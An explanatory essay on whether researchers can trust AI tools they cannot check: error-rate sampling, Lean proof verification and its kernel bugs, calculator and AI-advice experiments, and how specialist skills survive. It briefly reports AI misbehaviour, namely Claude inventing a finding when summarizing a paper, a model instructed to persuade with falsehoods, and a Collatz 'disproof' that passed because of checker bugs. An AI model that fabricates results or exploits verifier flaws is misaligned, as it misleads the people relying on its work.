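Developers usually assess AI models on such tasks with benchmarks, sets of test problems with answers or grading rules. A benchmark measures how a model did on those problems, but it doesn't define what would make the next summary correct. If the graders happen to prefer long summaries, a model can raise its score by writing more. Even with perfect graders, the score comes from a sample, which limits what it can show.

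Suppose a tool gets a share *p* of its answers wrong. The chance that it gets *n* independent random trials right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

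| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 27 billion | 1 in 9 billion |

The last row shows the Pentium's error rate for random divisions. At that rate, a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 percent chance of hitting the fault. Bryant's check found it in ten minutes because it didn't rely on sampling.

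The bound also holds only for inputs like those in the sample. The Pentium failed roughly eight times as often on Kaiser's reciprocals as on random divisions, and far more often still on Pratt's bruised integers. Similarly, a model that has summarized 300 sets of cardiology papers without a mistake might do worse on economics.

For a literature summary, someone also has to recognize the failures. If graders notice only half of a model's errors, 300 apparently perfect summaries bound the error rate at 2 percent instead of 1, and we rarely know what share the graders notice. If each summary takes an expert an hour to check, 3,000 of them would also take about a year and a half of full-time work.

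### Verifying the proof instead of the tool

A defender of AI tools can accept all of this and reply that verifying each output is enough, so nobody needs to verify the tool. If a proof is correct, it doesn't matter whether it came from a reliable model, an unreliable one or a lucky guess. This reply is right where a dependable check exists.

Mathematics is the best example. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does the checking. An AI model can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished steps.

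Until recently, translating an ordinary proof into a form that Lean could check took a huge amount of work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they needed only 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

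OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture went even faster. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models finished the proof on October 18, 2026, and had a Lean version the next day. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs were hard to confirm without expert review. With Lean, experts no longer had to check every step themselves.

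Some software can be verified in the same way. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a talk by the system's creator, describes how an AI model rewrote a widely used compression library. The new code passed the usual tests, and then the model proved it correct for every possible input, which no number of tests could have shown. Compression suits this kind of proof because it has an obvious specification: decompressing a compressed file should give back the original.

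The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, and an outdated version of Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it because of a different bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compared using a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

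Two days later, de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reported that a search had found several more kernel bugs and that Nanoda had caught all of them. That weakens Paulson's case, although people found these bugs by looking for them, not because anyone had believed a false theorem.

Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The verification is slightly circular because Lean's official kernel checked the proof, and bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still affect it. To guard against those bugs, Lean's developers made a second version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared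 in November.

### What is left for people to judge

Lean can confirm that someone has proved a statement but not that it is the statement they meant, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A natural-looking version in Lean makes this claim for all "natural numbers," but Lean counts 0 as one, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That version is false, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would come to light, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

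A formal statement sometimes covers less than people assume. About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but Xena reports that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily think it did. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

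A mathematician who knows Lean can usually check a statement quickly, but the classification of finite simple groups is an exception. Its original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages, and its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

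The formal proof may also differ from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 this gives −1 instead of 1. The correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, so Lean's check did not reveal the error in the written proof.

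Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one estimate, the written version requires bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. They claim only that Lean hasn't confirmed the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. The mismatch makes no difference to someone who only wants to use the main theorem, but a mathematician who borrowed that estimate for another problem would be relying on a step that Lean hadn't checked.

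People also have to work out what a result means. Quanta Magazine describes another AI discovery of a mathematical object, one that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. The mathematician Abouzaid said that formalization was making people confident in the statement, but the effort to digest the proof had "just begun." OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's later October manuscripts, including the one on local smoothing, "raw research data." The company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

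The proof assistant Lean supports the calculator objection for proof checking. It checks the steps of a proof much more reliably than a tired referee, so mathematicians could lose some speed at line-by-line checking without much harm. They still need to read definitions and recognize which theorems are worth proving. Lean also removes part of the worry that people can't judge work they couldn't have produced, because a student no longer has to find the faulty step. But it doesn't help a student who can't tell whether the theorem is the right one.

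### Colleagues don't have a specification either

Lean can't check a literature summary, but defenders of AI also argue that researchers trust their co-authors because those co-authors have been right before, even though nobody has a specification for a good co-author.

Scientists have trusted new instruments on similar grounds. When Galileo showed his telescope to the leaders of Venice in 1609, they could check it by looking at a distant ship and waiting for it to arrive. They could not check the mountains he soon reported on the Moon this way, so they had to assume that a telescope which worked on ships would also work on the sky.

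The comparison is fair. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, the company Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. All were minor and correctable, so mathematicians had been right to rely on work that no machine had checked. If an AI model had an equally good record on the same kind of work, it would be strange to trust it less just because it is a machine. But a colleague's record is useful partly because of other things we know about colleagues, some of which aren't true of AI models.

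One is that different people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of the errors in a paper. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent of the errors will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Two copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the second case, and thousands of laboratories that use one model could all get the same thing wrong. People also copy each other's mistakes. The 1996 paper may be one reason mathematicians took so long to find the object it had ruled out.

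Independence also gives less protection against someone who searches for an error that passes every check. The bugs in Lean and Nanoda were unrelated, so an accidental mistake would almost never have exploited both, but the construction of the Collatz "disproof" did. The Lean Language Reference therefore puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for them than for honest human work. This is a precaution, since Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs without being asked.

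We also know more about where a colleague's competence ends than where an AI model's does. A statistician who has never worked with genetic data will usually say so, and we could guess it from their publications. We can safely assume that anyone who proves hard theorems can also add fractions. These inferences come from long experience with people and are less dependable for AI models, which may succeed at a very difficult task and fail at one that looks easier. This makes the sampling bound harder to apply to a model, because it is harder to tell which new tasks are like the ones it has already done well.

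Colleagues and models also differ in accountability. A colleague risks their career by inventing a citation, so they have a reason to check their sources, and other people can ask them where a citation came from. A model has no career to lose, although its developer can lose customers. OpenAI did take some responsibility for its October results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a procedure for revising the papers, and Leech and colleagues count three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within days, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. But when a researcher publishes a study that an AI model designed, the responsibility falls mostly on the researcher, who can't do much to meet it without the skill to judge the design.

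Finally, a track record is informative only if the tool stays the same. People change slowly, but a company can replace a model overnight. The old version's 300 correct answers don't give a bound on the new version's error rate. The new version will probably be better on average, but it could still be worse at a particular laboratory's task. Researchers can avoid this problem by running a downloaded model that doesn't change, though they may miss improvements.

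A track record is therefore a reasonable basis for trusting a fixed model with a routine task, such as sorting papers by topic, if its users would notice mistakes. It is a weaker basis for letting a frequently updated model design studies in a new field.

A specification makes updates to a tool much easier to verify. Lean's developers are now simplifying its kernel, and Breitner is making the same changes to con-leche and revising its consistency proof to ensure that the changes don't introduce new errors. Engineers could repeat Bryant's ten-minute check whenever they changed the divider. A laboratory whose literature-review model has no specification must collect and grade summaries again each time it gets a new version.

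## Whether users notice wrong answers

A tool's good record is weak evidence that it is reliable if its users wouldn't have noticed its mistakes. Experiments that take the tool away from students or doctors don't measure whether they notice errors while using it. A more direct test is to give people a tool that sometimes gives wrong answers and watch how they respond.

### A rigged calculator

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, used an on-screen calculator to test whether people notice wrong answers. They told undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. In the first study, the calculator added 15 percent to the answers to two of six problems for half of the 240 students. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12.

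The researchers counted students as suspicious on a problem if they retyped the whole calculation, or if they saw the wrong answer but entered the right one. Of those who used the calculator, 20 of 94 showed suspicion on the subtraction and 8 of 109 on the division. Only 4 of the 120 students with the rigged calculator reported any suspicion at the end, but they were asked only for general feedback, so others may have noticed something without mentioning it. The problems weren't too hard, since 97.5 percent of students with a working calculator got the subtraction right and 87 percent the division.

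The 15 percent error may have been too subtle. The second study, with 120 students at another university, used a calculator that added 120 percent, after smaller errors had made little difference in pilot tests. It also included two problems on which the calculator's answers broke basic rules. The calculator gave a negative answer to −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although half of a number below 1 can't be more than 1. The third study repeated the second with 122 students and offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

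| Problem | Wrong answer shown | Suspicious, study 1 | Suspicious, study 2 | Suspicious, study 3 (prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 60 in study 1, then 114 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 648 in study 1, then 1,240 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | −63 | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 3.45 | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

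At the end, 47 of 120 students in the second study and 54 of 122 in the third reported suspicion. Students who could win the prize did better on the other math questions, but they weren't more suspicious overall. The prize was small and rewarded good work in general, so the result doesn't show what people would do with more at stake.

In all three studies, the students who noticed tended to be more numerate, scoring higher on questions about fractions, probability, estimation and similar topics. Concrete wording also helped in the second and third studies, where some students had to subtract 1942 from 1994 and others had to work out how old their grandmother was in 1994 if she was born in 1942. An answer of 114 doesn't look odd as a bare number, but it is impossible as her age. LaCour and colleagues compared the three studies and found that larger errors made students more suspicious only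 when the wording was concrete. Delaying the calculator's answer by four seconds, which might have encouraged students to estimate it first, had no detectable effect.

More numerate students used the calculator as much as everyone else. Students who became suspicious didn't use it any less afterwards, either.

### What keeps calculator users safe

If a tool fails rarely enough, it hardly matters whether its users watch for errors. Most of these students didn't notice a small error in the difference between two dates, so calculators must be safe mainly because they rarely fail, rather than because people would notice a wrong answer.

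A reliable calculator doesn't protect people from their own mistakes, though, and the researchers rigged the answers to imitate typing errors and badly chosen procedures. They left one problem unrigged, which asked students to simplify −5.25². The square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is −27.5625. Only 7 of 120 students in the second study got it right, mostly because the others thought the minus signs would cancel, a mistake that no improvement to the calculator would have prevented.

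The results on numeracy give the calculator objection less support. If noticing errors takes an understanding of numbers, and relying on the tool weakens that understanding, people will catch fewer errors the longer they use it. LaCour told Times Higher Education (*Students fail to spot simple calculator errors*, 2019) that students have had less practice than earlier generations at calculating simple problems by hand.

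But the experiments don't show that less practice was the cause. The researchers didn't train students in numeracy, and the numerate students may also have been more careful or confident. The numeracy tests mostly measured understanding, not speed, and someone might keep that understanding after forgetting long division. LaCour and colleagues say calculators are now so common that nobody could run a controlled experiment on whether they have made students worse at mathematics.

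### Wrong answers that come with reasons

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a similar experiment with AI. They gave participants questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

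People consulted the AI assistant on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no AI, they scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, people accepted 80 percent of the wrong answers. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even after it had made errors. Those who trusted AI less, enjoyed thinking hard or scored higher on reasoning ability were less likely to follow the assistant.

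Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a calculator. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that with a calculator "human reasoning stays in charge." But the students who accepted that a woman born in 1942 was 114 in 1994 seem to have surrendered to a calculator too, at least for one sum, which suggests that the difference is smaller than Nave describes.

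A calculator gives only a number, but a language model can also argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discuss five of them with a model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

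In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 95 percent of those it had always advised correctly, and 61 percent of those it had misled four times in a row. It was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. The later experiments showed how much the feedback mattered:

| | Followed a model that had always been right | Followed a model that had always been wrong |
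|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, then, a model's track record made no useful difference to whether people believed it. Feedback also helped in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments. People who were paid for each correct answer and told immediately whether they were right overrode the AI's errors much more often, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

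We shouldn't expect the same percentages in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues instructed their model, the since-retired GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. A model that makes a mistake without such instructions may back down when a user questions it. The need for feedback is more likely to carry over, because people often ask a model about things they don't know. Someone reading an AI summary often has nothing to check it against, whereas Nicely could compare his Pentium's results with published counts and an older computer's results.

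In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper in April 2026. Claude told him the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The paper was about using poetry workshops to learn what people thought about environmental change, and it contained no such figure. Illingworth recognized the error because he had written the paper. Other readers could have found it by opening the paper, but nothing in the summary would have given them a reason to check.

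### What scientists do with the answers

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the model's output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise.

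The follow-up rate doesn't measure how often scientists checked answers, because Liao and colleagues counted any request for clarification, checking or revision. Asking for a shorter paragraph would count, but silently comparing the answer with the original paper, or running the code and looking at the result, would not. The true rate of checking could therefore be higher or lower than a third. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), gives the follow-up rates for different activities. Writing had the highest rate, at 38 percent, compared with 34 percent for research software and for analyzing evidence and theory, which suggests that many follow-ups were about wording.

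Shan and Chatterji work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Liao is its paid contractor. The company benefits if scientists appear to be supervising its product, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. According to 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, critics also pointed out that software sorted the messages without anyone reading them, and that the participants were already interested in using AI.

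Other evidence suggests that scientists check AI answers at least some of the time. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* describes interviews with 17 scientists, several of whom compared AI answers with the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favored hypothesis. Comparing a summary with the papers it cites can expose subtle errors but not omitted studies, because the summary doesn't cite them.

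### When not checking is reasonable

A defender of AI tools can reply that nobody should check everything, because checking takes time. In OpenAI's survey of 251 scientists, about 45 percent named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other. In *AI in Science*, a study led by Google (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but that they spent substantial time verifying its output. If they verified all of it, they might save very little time.

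Shaw and Nave's results also give some support to trusting the tool. If access to AI adds 25 points when the AI is right and costs 15 when it is wrong, then it helps on average whenever the AI is right more than a share *p* of the time, where

25*p* = 15(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 0.375. By this calculation, even an assistant that was wrong on half of the questions would have raised people's scores by 5 points. But the questions were designed to induce mistakes, so participants had less to lose by giving up their own answers than an expert would in their own field. The calculation also counts every error equally.

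Selective checking is probably the right policy for most researchers, but it works only if they know where the tool is weak. Suppose a model gives 90 answers, 9 of which are wrong, and a researcher has time to check only 30 answers properly. If they choose at random, they will find about 3 errors. If they know which kinds of request the model handles badly, they might find 8. If they are mistaken about its weaknesses and mostly check the kinds it handles well, they might find only 1.

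The scientists who followed up more on requests that needed expertise may have chosen well, but a task's difficulty for a person doesn't always match its difficulty for a model. Summarizing Illingworth's paper looks easy, so a researcher who checked only difficult requests would probably have accepted the 27 percent. LaCour's students were less suspicious of the division than of the subtraction, probably because the division was harder to do in their heads, so they were less likely to notice the calculator's errors on the problems where they needed it more.

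Researchers can learn a model's weaknesses if they get feedback. Programmers get some automatically because faulty code often crashes, although code that runs can still give the wrong result. For a literature review, researchers may have to create their own feedback, for example by checking a random sample of the answers they would otherwise have accepted. If 100 such answers are all right, the error rate among the rest is probably below 3 percent. But a trainee who doesn't know the field could miss errors in the sample and conclude that the model was reliable.

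## How many people must keep the skill

A trainee who can't judge a sample of AI answers could ask someone who knows the field. Perhaps everyone else can safely lose a skill if a few specialists keep it. In 1994, a handful of people who could check the Pentium chip's arithmetic found its division error, and other users learned of it from them.

### Trusting people who know

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburetor. He could get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them in one lifetime. He thinks it is still rational to believe something if we have good reasons to think another person has good reasons to believe it. For example, a patient may know nothing about heart rhythms but have good reason to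 think a cardiologist does.

Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. No author could have done this alone, and many wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

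A scientist who can no longer do a calculation is in much the same position as those authors, as long as someone else still can. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose a statistician accepts an analysis because a colleague approved it, and the colleague approved it because an AI model found no problems. Nobody in that chain has checked the analysis, and adding more colleagues who trust each other wouldn't help.

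Hardwig explains why we can rely on specialists, but not why anyone would remain one once a tool does the work better. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) shows how choices that make sense for each scientist can be bad for science. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray crystallography gives an individual a better chance than guessing and building models, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

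In one version of his model, *n* people using a method succeed with probability

*p*(1 − e⁻ᶜⁿ)

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and *c* is how quickly extra people help. If *N* people have to choose between two methods, the best number to put on the better one is

(*cN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*c*

Suppose the better method is to use an AI model and the other is to work without one. With 100 researchers, *c* = 0.05, *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.3, the community has a 60 percent chance of success if everyone uses AI. If 57 people use it and 43 don't, the chance rises to 83 percent. (Kitcher assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed.)

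The formula also shows when it is wasteful to have a minority work without AI. With these values of *N* and *c*, everyone should use AI if it is more than about 148 times as promising as working without it. Long division is roughly in this situation, since nobody needs to keep practising it as an alternative way to find quotients.

Kitcher wrote about ways to solve a problem, not skills kept in reserve, but the conflict between individual and community is similar. A researcher who works without AI may be useful to the field and still publish less than their colleagues. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2010) observes that grants, prizes and prestige lead scientists to divide their efforts without anyone planning it. Those incentives can support a minority whose method might lead to a famous discovery, but they probably do less for someone who can still do by hand what a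 model usually gets right.

### A hundred checkers

A community can catch faults that nearly all its members would miss. Suppose *k* people check a tool independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular fault. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95ᵏ, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Independent checkers | Chance that someone catches the fault |
|---|---|
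| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

The result depends heavily on people checking independently. If all 100 people ask the same AI model, they will all miss whatever it misses, and the chance stays at 5 percent. Using models from different companies may not help much. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* reports an experiment in which 12 leading models from four companies produced similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. The experiment tested idea generation rather than error detection, but it is a reason not to count 12 models as 12 independent checkers.

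People can also share blind spots. Suppose nobody in the field has learned to recognize half of the faults, and each checker has a 10 percent chance of catching any given fault in the other half. The average chance of catching a fault is still 5 percent, but 100 checkers will find only about half of the faults, and another thousand with the same training wouldn't find any more.

People also need a reason to check. According to Hardwig, scientists don't repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it." If only 10 of the 100 people check, the chance of catching the fault drops to 40 percent. Each person has less reason to check if they assume the other 99 are doing it.

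Someone who notices a fault must then reach a person who can act on it, which took Nicely several tries. If only one in five people who notice a fault manages this, each checker's 5 percent chance of noticing it becomes a 1 percent chance of getting it fixed, and 100 checkers together have a 63 percent chance.

A fault can do damage before someone reports it. If one person checks the tool each month, finding the fault will take 20 months on average. If five papers a month rely on the tool, about 100 papers will be affected by then.

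### Knowing when to ask

Most checks begin with a suspicion, and a user who knows nothing about a task may never have one. Hardwig admits that if he suspected his doctor was incompetent, he "would have to know what doctors know" to find out whether he was right. He takes this as a reason for laypeople to defer to experts, but it is also a reason to worry about users who can't check a tool at all, because they can't tell when they need an expert. Similarly, the officers of the Royal Majesty had a backup receiver but didn't realize they needed it.

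Suppose users notice only 5 percent of errors and bring them to a specialist, who can correct 90 percent of those. The specialist will then correct 4.5 percent of all errors. A perfect specialist would raise that only to 5 percent, but if users noticed half of the errors, the original specialist would correct 45 percent.

But specialists can test samples of a tool's output without waiting for users to call them, much as doctors screen people who feel healthy. This works well for tasks that people do thousands of times, such as sorting papers by topic. It is less useful for a one-off research result, which a specialist might not look at unless the researcher asks. For that kind of work, users need to know enough to notice that a wrong answer is odd, but they often don't need to be able to do the task themselves. LaCour's students could see, without doing the subtraction, that their grandmother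 wasn't 114.

Hardwig's account also implies that one specialist isn't enough. Laypeople who doubt an expert can ask whether the expert is biased or dishonest, but they can't judge the expert's arguments. Other experts can judge them, so Hardwig thinks it matters less if one expert is biased. If only one person in the world could still do a task, everyone else would have to take that person's word.

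### What written records leave out

Long division could survive a century of disuse because a textbook can explain every step, but some skills are hard to learn from books. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. His paper *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. One group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article gives enough detail to prove that its authors succeeded, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it."

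Some of those authors left out details on purpose, but in other cases scientists don't know what they have left out. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, uses *tacit knowledge* to mean abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but can't, or don't, put into formulas, diagrams or written instructions.

His example is a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, which mattered to people designing gravitational-wave detectors. Physicists in Moscow had reported very slow decay for about 20 years, but nobody in the West could get the same result. A group in Glasgow succeeded in June 1999, after the two teams had exchanged visits. By watching a Russian colleague, the Glasgow group learned to hang the crystal from a very short thread and to keep adjusting the set-up for days before trusting a measurement. One of the Russian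 papers mentioned a fatty film on the thread. An editorial in Nature adds that one of the Russians sometimes applied this film by running the thread across his nose or behind his ear.

Collins expects scientists to explain much of their tacit knowledge as they come to understand their experiments better, or to build it into equipment that anyone can switch on. His examples come from laboratories, where it is easy to see whether a laser works. He thought theoretical work involved tacit knowledge too, but in 1974 he didn't know how to study it directly. Schwartz's distrust of an odd logarithmic term may be an example of this knowledge, although a patient physicist could perhaps have explained it in writing.

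### Whether a small reserve lasts

If a skill is partly tacit, it can be lost when the people who have it die. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, that even the skill of designing nuclear weapons could be lost this way. Most people assume that nobody can "uninvent" the bomb, because the basic physics has been public for decades.

MacKenzie and Spinardi began with the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists understood the principle of the bomb by early 1943 and expected the rest to be fairly easy. The first plan called for 43 people, including secretaries, but within three years the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. The Soviet Union and Britain later tried to copy an American design, and both ended up reinventing much of it.

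The two sociologists also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had enormous computer programs but said the programs left out important parts of the physics, so somebody had to judge which results to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found he couldn't.

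One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. This supports the community view, since 50 people held the skill for a whole country. But a reserve like this has to keep replacing its members. If designers train for ten years and then work for 25, the laboratories need two new ones a year to keep 50, and so about 20 people in training at any time.

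Suppose a laboratory stops recruiting designers for ten years. Nobody would notice a shortage during that time, because people already in training would keep qualifying. The number of designers would then fall by two a year and reach 30 before the first new recruits were ready. If the laboratory waited for signs of a shortage before recruiting again, the number would fall even lower.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that people would have to reinvent nuclear weapons after a gap of perhaps two generations. This is a forecast, since no such gap has occurred. Designers who feared a ban on testing also had a reason to emphasize how much depended on their judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later designers would have some advantages over the first ones, since they would know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was, and could learn related skills from civilian nuclear power.

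### Where new specialists come from

Scientists usually acquire tacit knowledge as trainees, by doing routine work alongside more experienced people. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, published in Nature in 2026, warns that AI could take over this work before anyone has found another way to teach what trainees learn from it. They learn, for example, what reasonable data look like and whether a result fits with earlier research, and people need the same knowledge to supervise AI. The article asks whether science exists only to collect facts or also to maintain a community of people who know things.

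*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that earlier automation threatened training less than AI does. Cash machines replaced some of the work in banks but left newcomers other ways into the job, whereas AI often takes over the entry-level work through which people become experts. The paper's main example is software, where several sources report weaker demand for junior developers.

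AI models may not be able to preserve what trainees would have learned, because much of it is never published. *Agentic AI Scientists* points out that papers mostly leave out failed attempts and the practical details of which procedures work, so models trained on those papers don't learn this information. But some of this knowledge can be recorded. In a 2016 study the paper describes, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making certain crystals than experienced chemists did. Laboratories could therefore preserve more of what they know by keeping better records of failed attempts.

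Counting junior jobs could also miss part of the problem. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices exchange their labor for training and become as skilled as the expert they work for. Suppose an expert with a skill of 10 employs four novices. If a machine takes over half of their work, two of them may go to work for an expert with a skill of 6. All four still have jobs, and total output has risen, but the next generation's average skill is 8 instead of 10.

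The effect can also go the other way. If AI reduces the time experts spend supervising each project, the best of them might take on more novices, and skill would spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like the first case. But that evidence doesn't yet show which mentors the displaced novices end up with, and the model describes the economy in general, not universities.

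Trainees could also keep their jobs and mentors but talk to the mentors less. Hong and Drew (2026) note in *Who Do You Trust More* that an AI assistant is always available and never impatient, while criticism from a senior colleague can feel hostile. A student who takes every problem to the assistant might never learn the kind of unwritten tricks that the Glasgow physicists picked up by watching someone work.

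Institutions can preserve a skill by continuing to train people in it. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its laboratories got new experimental facilities and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, they used these to recruit and train a new generation of designers. Senior managers said that the program built and tested people's judgment much as nuclear tests once had. Others disagree, and the dispute is hard to settle without a nuclear test. Designers who have only compared their judgment with simulations might share the simulations' mistakes.

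A university could preserve most research skills far more cheaply, for example by having doctoral students do some analyses without AI and compare their results with a model's. As with trainees' routine work, though, the laboratory that pays for this may not be the one that benefits. Governments will pay to preserve nuclear weapons skills, but they may be less willing to pay for others, such as the statistical analysis of bird migration.

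### What users, fields and institutions need

Every user needs enough skill to notice when an answer in their own work makes no sense, and needs to know whom to ask about it. For a calculation, that might mean knowing roughly how big the result should be. For a literature summary, it means being able to check whether a cited paper supports the claim. Users need less skill if specialists regularly test the tool on the same kind of task, and more if nobody else will look at the result before people act on it.

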